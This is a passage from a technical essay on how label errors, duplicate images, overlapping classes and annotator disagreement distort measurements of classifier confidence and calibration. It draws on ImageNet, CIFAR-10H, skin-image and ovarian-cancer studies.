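| Confidence | Real errors | Right answers with a wrong label | Share of apparent errors due to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 30 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

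At 0.99 confidence, the classifier would also appear to be right only 94% of the time, so it would look overconfident even though it is calibrated. The log score would worsen most, because it penalises each of those 50 answers heavily.

Real label errors are less evenly spread and cluster in classes such as the weasels, where a classifier may well hesitate. The exact percentages will differ, but the closest available evidence fits the general pattern. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for pictures where a network gave some other label a much higher probability than it gave the official one. They showed each of these pictures to five online workers and counted the label as an error if fewer than three thought it applied.

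| Test set | Pictures flagged | Label errors | Share of flagged pictures | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.8% |

When the network strongly disagreed with an ImageNet label, the label was therefore more likely to be faulty than not, but on CIFAR-10, four out of five flagged labels were fine. In 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet cases, most workers preferred the network's label, and in another 597, most thought both labels applied. In the rest, either most workers thought neither label applied or there was no majority.

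A ResNet-50 like the one used for ImageNet makes about 12,000 apparent errors on the validation set, so Northcutt and colleagues checked fewer than half of them. Without the same check on the rest, we can't tell from these figures how much more common bad labels are among the most confident errors.

Duplicate pictures are another likely source of confident errors. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation pictures also appear in the training set, always with a different label. When they retrained a ResNet-50 without the training copies, its accuracy on those 797 pictures rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. The original network had apparently learned the training labels for some of these pictures, and those answers counted as errors because the validation labels were different.

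Bad labels can make wrong answers count as correct, as well as the reverse. On the mislabelled pictures, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Beyer and colleagues found a similar effect in pictures of desktop computers, which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but the best networks matched it 71% of the time. They must have learned which object ImageNet's label usually names. A confident, correct answer on such a picture therefore partly reflects the network's ability to predict how the collection was labelled.

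### "Screen" and "monitor"

The 2020 trust results were especially low for ImageNet's "screen" and "monitor" classes. After looking at the validation pictures, Vasudevan and colleagues treated the two as the same class and counted either answer as right. Kisel and colleagues also called the pair questionable.

A network might give a clear photograph of a computer display a probability of 0.48 for "monitor" and 0.47 for "screen". If the label is "monitor", the network's answer is correct but hesitant, with a trust score of 0.48. If the label is "screen", the answer is wrong and its trust score is 0.52. If the two classes were merged, the answer would be correct in either case, with a confidence and trust score of 0.95.

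The low trust on these classes in 2020 therefore partly reflects the labels. The overlap explains why ResNet-50's right answers on monitors were hesitant, and why many of its wrong answers had similar confidence. It explains the high-confidence errors less fully, because a network that can't distinguish two classes should be hesitant about both. Some of those errors may involve other objects in the picture, such as the computer. Recomputing the trust scores with the two classes merged would show how much of the low trust remains.

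### Six out of ten people say "wolf"

People can disagree about what an image shows. For example, six of ten people might label a blurry photograph of an animal "wolf" while the other four label it "husky". The test set records the majority label, "wolf". One classifier answers "wolf" with 0.60 confidence, which equals the share of people who chose that label, and another answers "wolf" with 0.99. The table gives each classifier's score against the majority label and its average score against the label of a randomly chosen person.

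| Score | Confidence 0.60 | Confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss, majority label | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Brier loss, random person's label | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Trust score, majority label | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Trust score, random person's label | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The first classifier looks much worse than the second when scored against the majority label, because its answer is correct but hesitant. It has the lower Brier loss when both are scored against individual people's labels. The second still gets the better trust score, because that score rewards exaggerated confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong.

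If the developers recalibrated the first classifier on 100 pictures like this one, all with the majority label "wolf", it would appear to be right every time at a confidence of only 0.60. Temperature scaling would keep lowering the temperature to raise the confidence, which would already be 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. In practice, the recalibration set also contains errors and clearer pictures, which limit how far the temperature falls.

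In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to demonstrate the problem. They created three groups of points, two with clear labels and one on which simulated annotators split 70 to 30, and trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling on those labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. The ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against individual annotators' labels.

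### Recalibrating to individual people's labels

Tao and colleagues address this by fitting the temperature to individual people's labels. They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from about 51 people for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and on two collections of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. Results were similar on a collection of texts. In the table below, every method adjusts a single temperature, and the ECE is measured against labels drawn at random from those the annotators gave.

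| Pictures and network | No recalibration | Majority labels | All annotators' labels | One random label per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.3% | 17.0% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
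| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.6% | 24.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Unlike in the artificial example, recalibrating to majority labels helped here, because the networks were overconfident even against those labels. But it didn't lower their confidence enough. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with all annotators' labels.

In the last column, one label per picture worked about as well as 51, provided it came from a randomly chosen person, which is useful for anyone with a limited budget. With many pictures like the wolf, about 60% of such labels would be "wolf" and 40% "husky", so a confidence of 0.60 in "wolf" would give the best average log score. Majority voting removes this split from the labels.

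A more flexible recalibration method didn't help when it used majority labels. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, a method with a separate adjustment for every pair of classes had an ECE of 4.5% with majority labels, slightly worse than plain temperature scaling. With all the annotators' labels, its ECE was 1.3%.

When only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues suggest estimating the disagreement among people from the network's uncertainty. If the network gives the majority label an average probability of 0.8, the labels used for recalibration spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over all the classes. However, a network's uncertainty can be a poor guide to how much people disagree. The method lowered the ECE to 1.6% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for ViT-S/16 on ISIC 2019.

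The skin results are weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10H results because software simulated the annotators. The software assumed that doctors disagree equally often about every picture of a given condition, so it gave a textbook melanoma as much disagreement as an unclear one. Tao and colleagues also put average agreement on CIFAR-10H at about 80%, which is hard to reconcile with their results. If people agreed with the network only 80% of the time, an ECE of 5% would mean an average confidence of at most 85%. But ResNet-50 matched 97% of the majority labels, so recalibrating to those labels should then have raised its confidence instead of lowering it. The true agreement is probably above 90%.

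A more basic objection is that a classifier's confidence shouldn't always match how people's labels are split. The animal in the photograph is either a wolf or a husky, and if animals that six out of ten people call wolves turn out to be wolves 95% of the time, the right confidence in "wolf" is 0.95. Similarly, a biopsy can often settle whether a skin lesion is cancer, and a patient needs to know the chance of cancer, not the share of doctors who suspect it. When a reliable test exists, developers should recalibrate to its results. Individual labels are the better choice when the goal is to predict how people would describe a picture, or when nothing more reliable than human judgement is available.

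### Patients near the cutoff

A label can be uncertain even when it comes from a measurement. Pastori, Fati and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline*, trained a network to predict from a CT scan whether a patient's tumours would respond to chemotherapy. Under the standard rules they used, a patient is a responder if her total tumour size shrinks by at least 30%. Patients whose tumours shrink by 29% and 31% therefore get opposite labels, even though a small difference in measurement could have reversed them.

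The researchers developed the network on 226 patients and tested it on 54 others, of whom it classified 36 correctly. They then manually reviewed the hesitant correct answers and the confident errors. Many of the hesitant correct answers were for patients close to the 30% cutoff, where hesitation is reasonable. Closeness to the cutoff could not fully explain the confident errors, so the researchers treated those as possible network failures that need further review.

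This is the pattern one would hope for, but the evidence is thin. Pastori and colleagues don't give the number of cases in either group or the confidence that separated them. Their calibration results suggest very few confident errors. The nine patients with the lowest predicted chance of response, 0.13 on average, included three who responded. All seven patients with the highest predicted chance, 0.87 on average, responded. If only these two groups count as confident, the network made three confident errors. Without also knowing how many of the confident correct answers were near the cutoff, we can't tell whether hesitation was linked to being near the cutoff.

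The researchers describe the network as underconfident about response and consider this caution desirable. But underestimating the probability of response also means overestimating the probability of non-response. For the nine patients at 0.13, the network was on average 87% confident that chemotherapy would fail, but it failed for only six (67%). If doctors acted on those predictions, some patients might miss a treatment that would have worked.

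### What inspecting confident errors can establish

Checking confident errors is an efficient way to find problems in a test set, because bad labels, duplicates and overlapping classes are likely to turn up among them. It can also reveal what a classifier has learned. When their network wrongly labelled a picture "dishwasher", Vasudevan and colleagues looked at the ten most similar training pictures. Eight showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. The network had probably learned to recognise the dishes, much as the invented classifier in the first section learned to recognise the road.

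Reviewers can't estimate accuracy fairly by checking only the apparent errors, because correcting those labels can raise the classifier's score but hardly ever lower it. In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 answers at 0.99 confidence were apparent errors. If a review finds that 50 of them were counted as errors only because the label was wrong, 10 remain. But if 20 of the other 940 answers are wrong and happen to match a wrong label, the classifier really made 30 errors. Finding those 20 requires checking a sample of the answers that counted as right. Reviewers also need that sample to judge whether the classifier is overconfident, since errors alone can't show this.

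Reviewers should also judge the picture before they see which label came from the classifier and how confident it was. In one case, Vasudevan's panel had to decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, though only its colour suggested it. They identified the city from a bridge in the background and found photographs of taxis there with the same model and style of licence plate, so the classifier was right. This care makes the correction convincing, but the panel didn't examine the answers that already matched their labels as closely.
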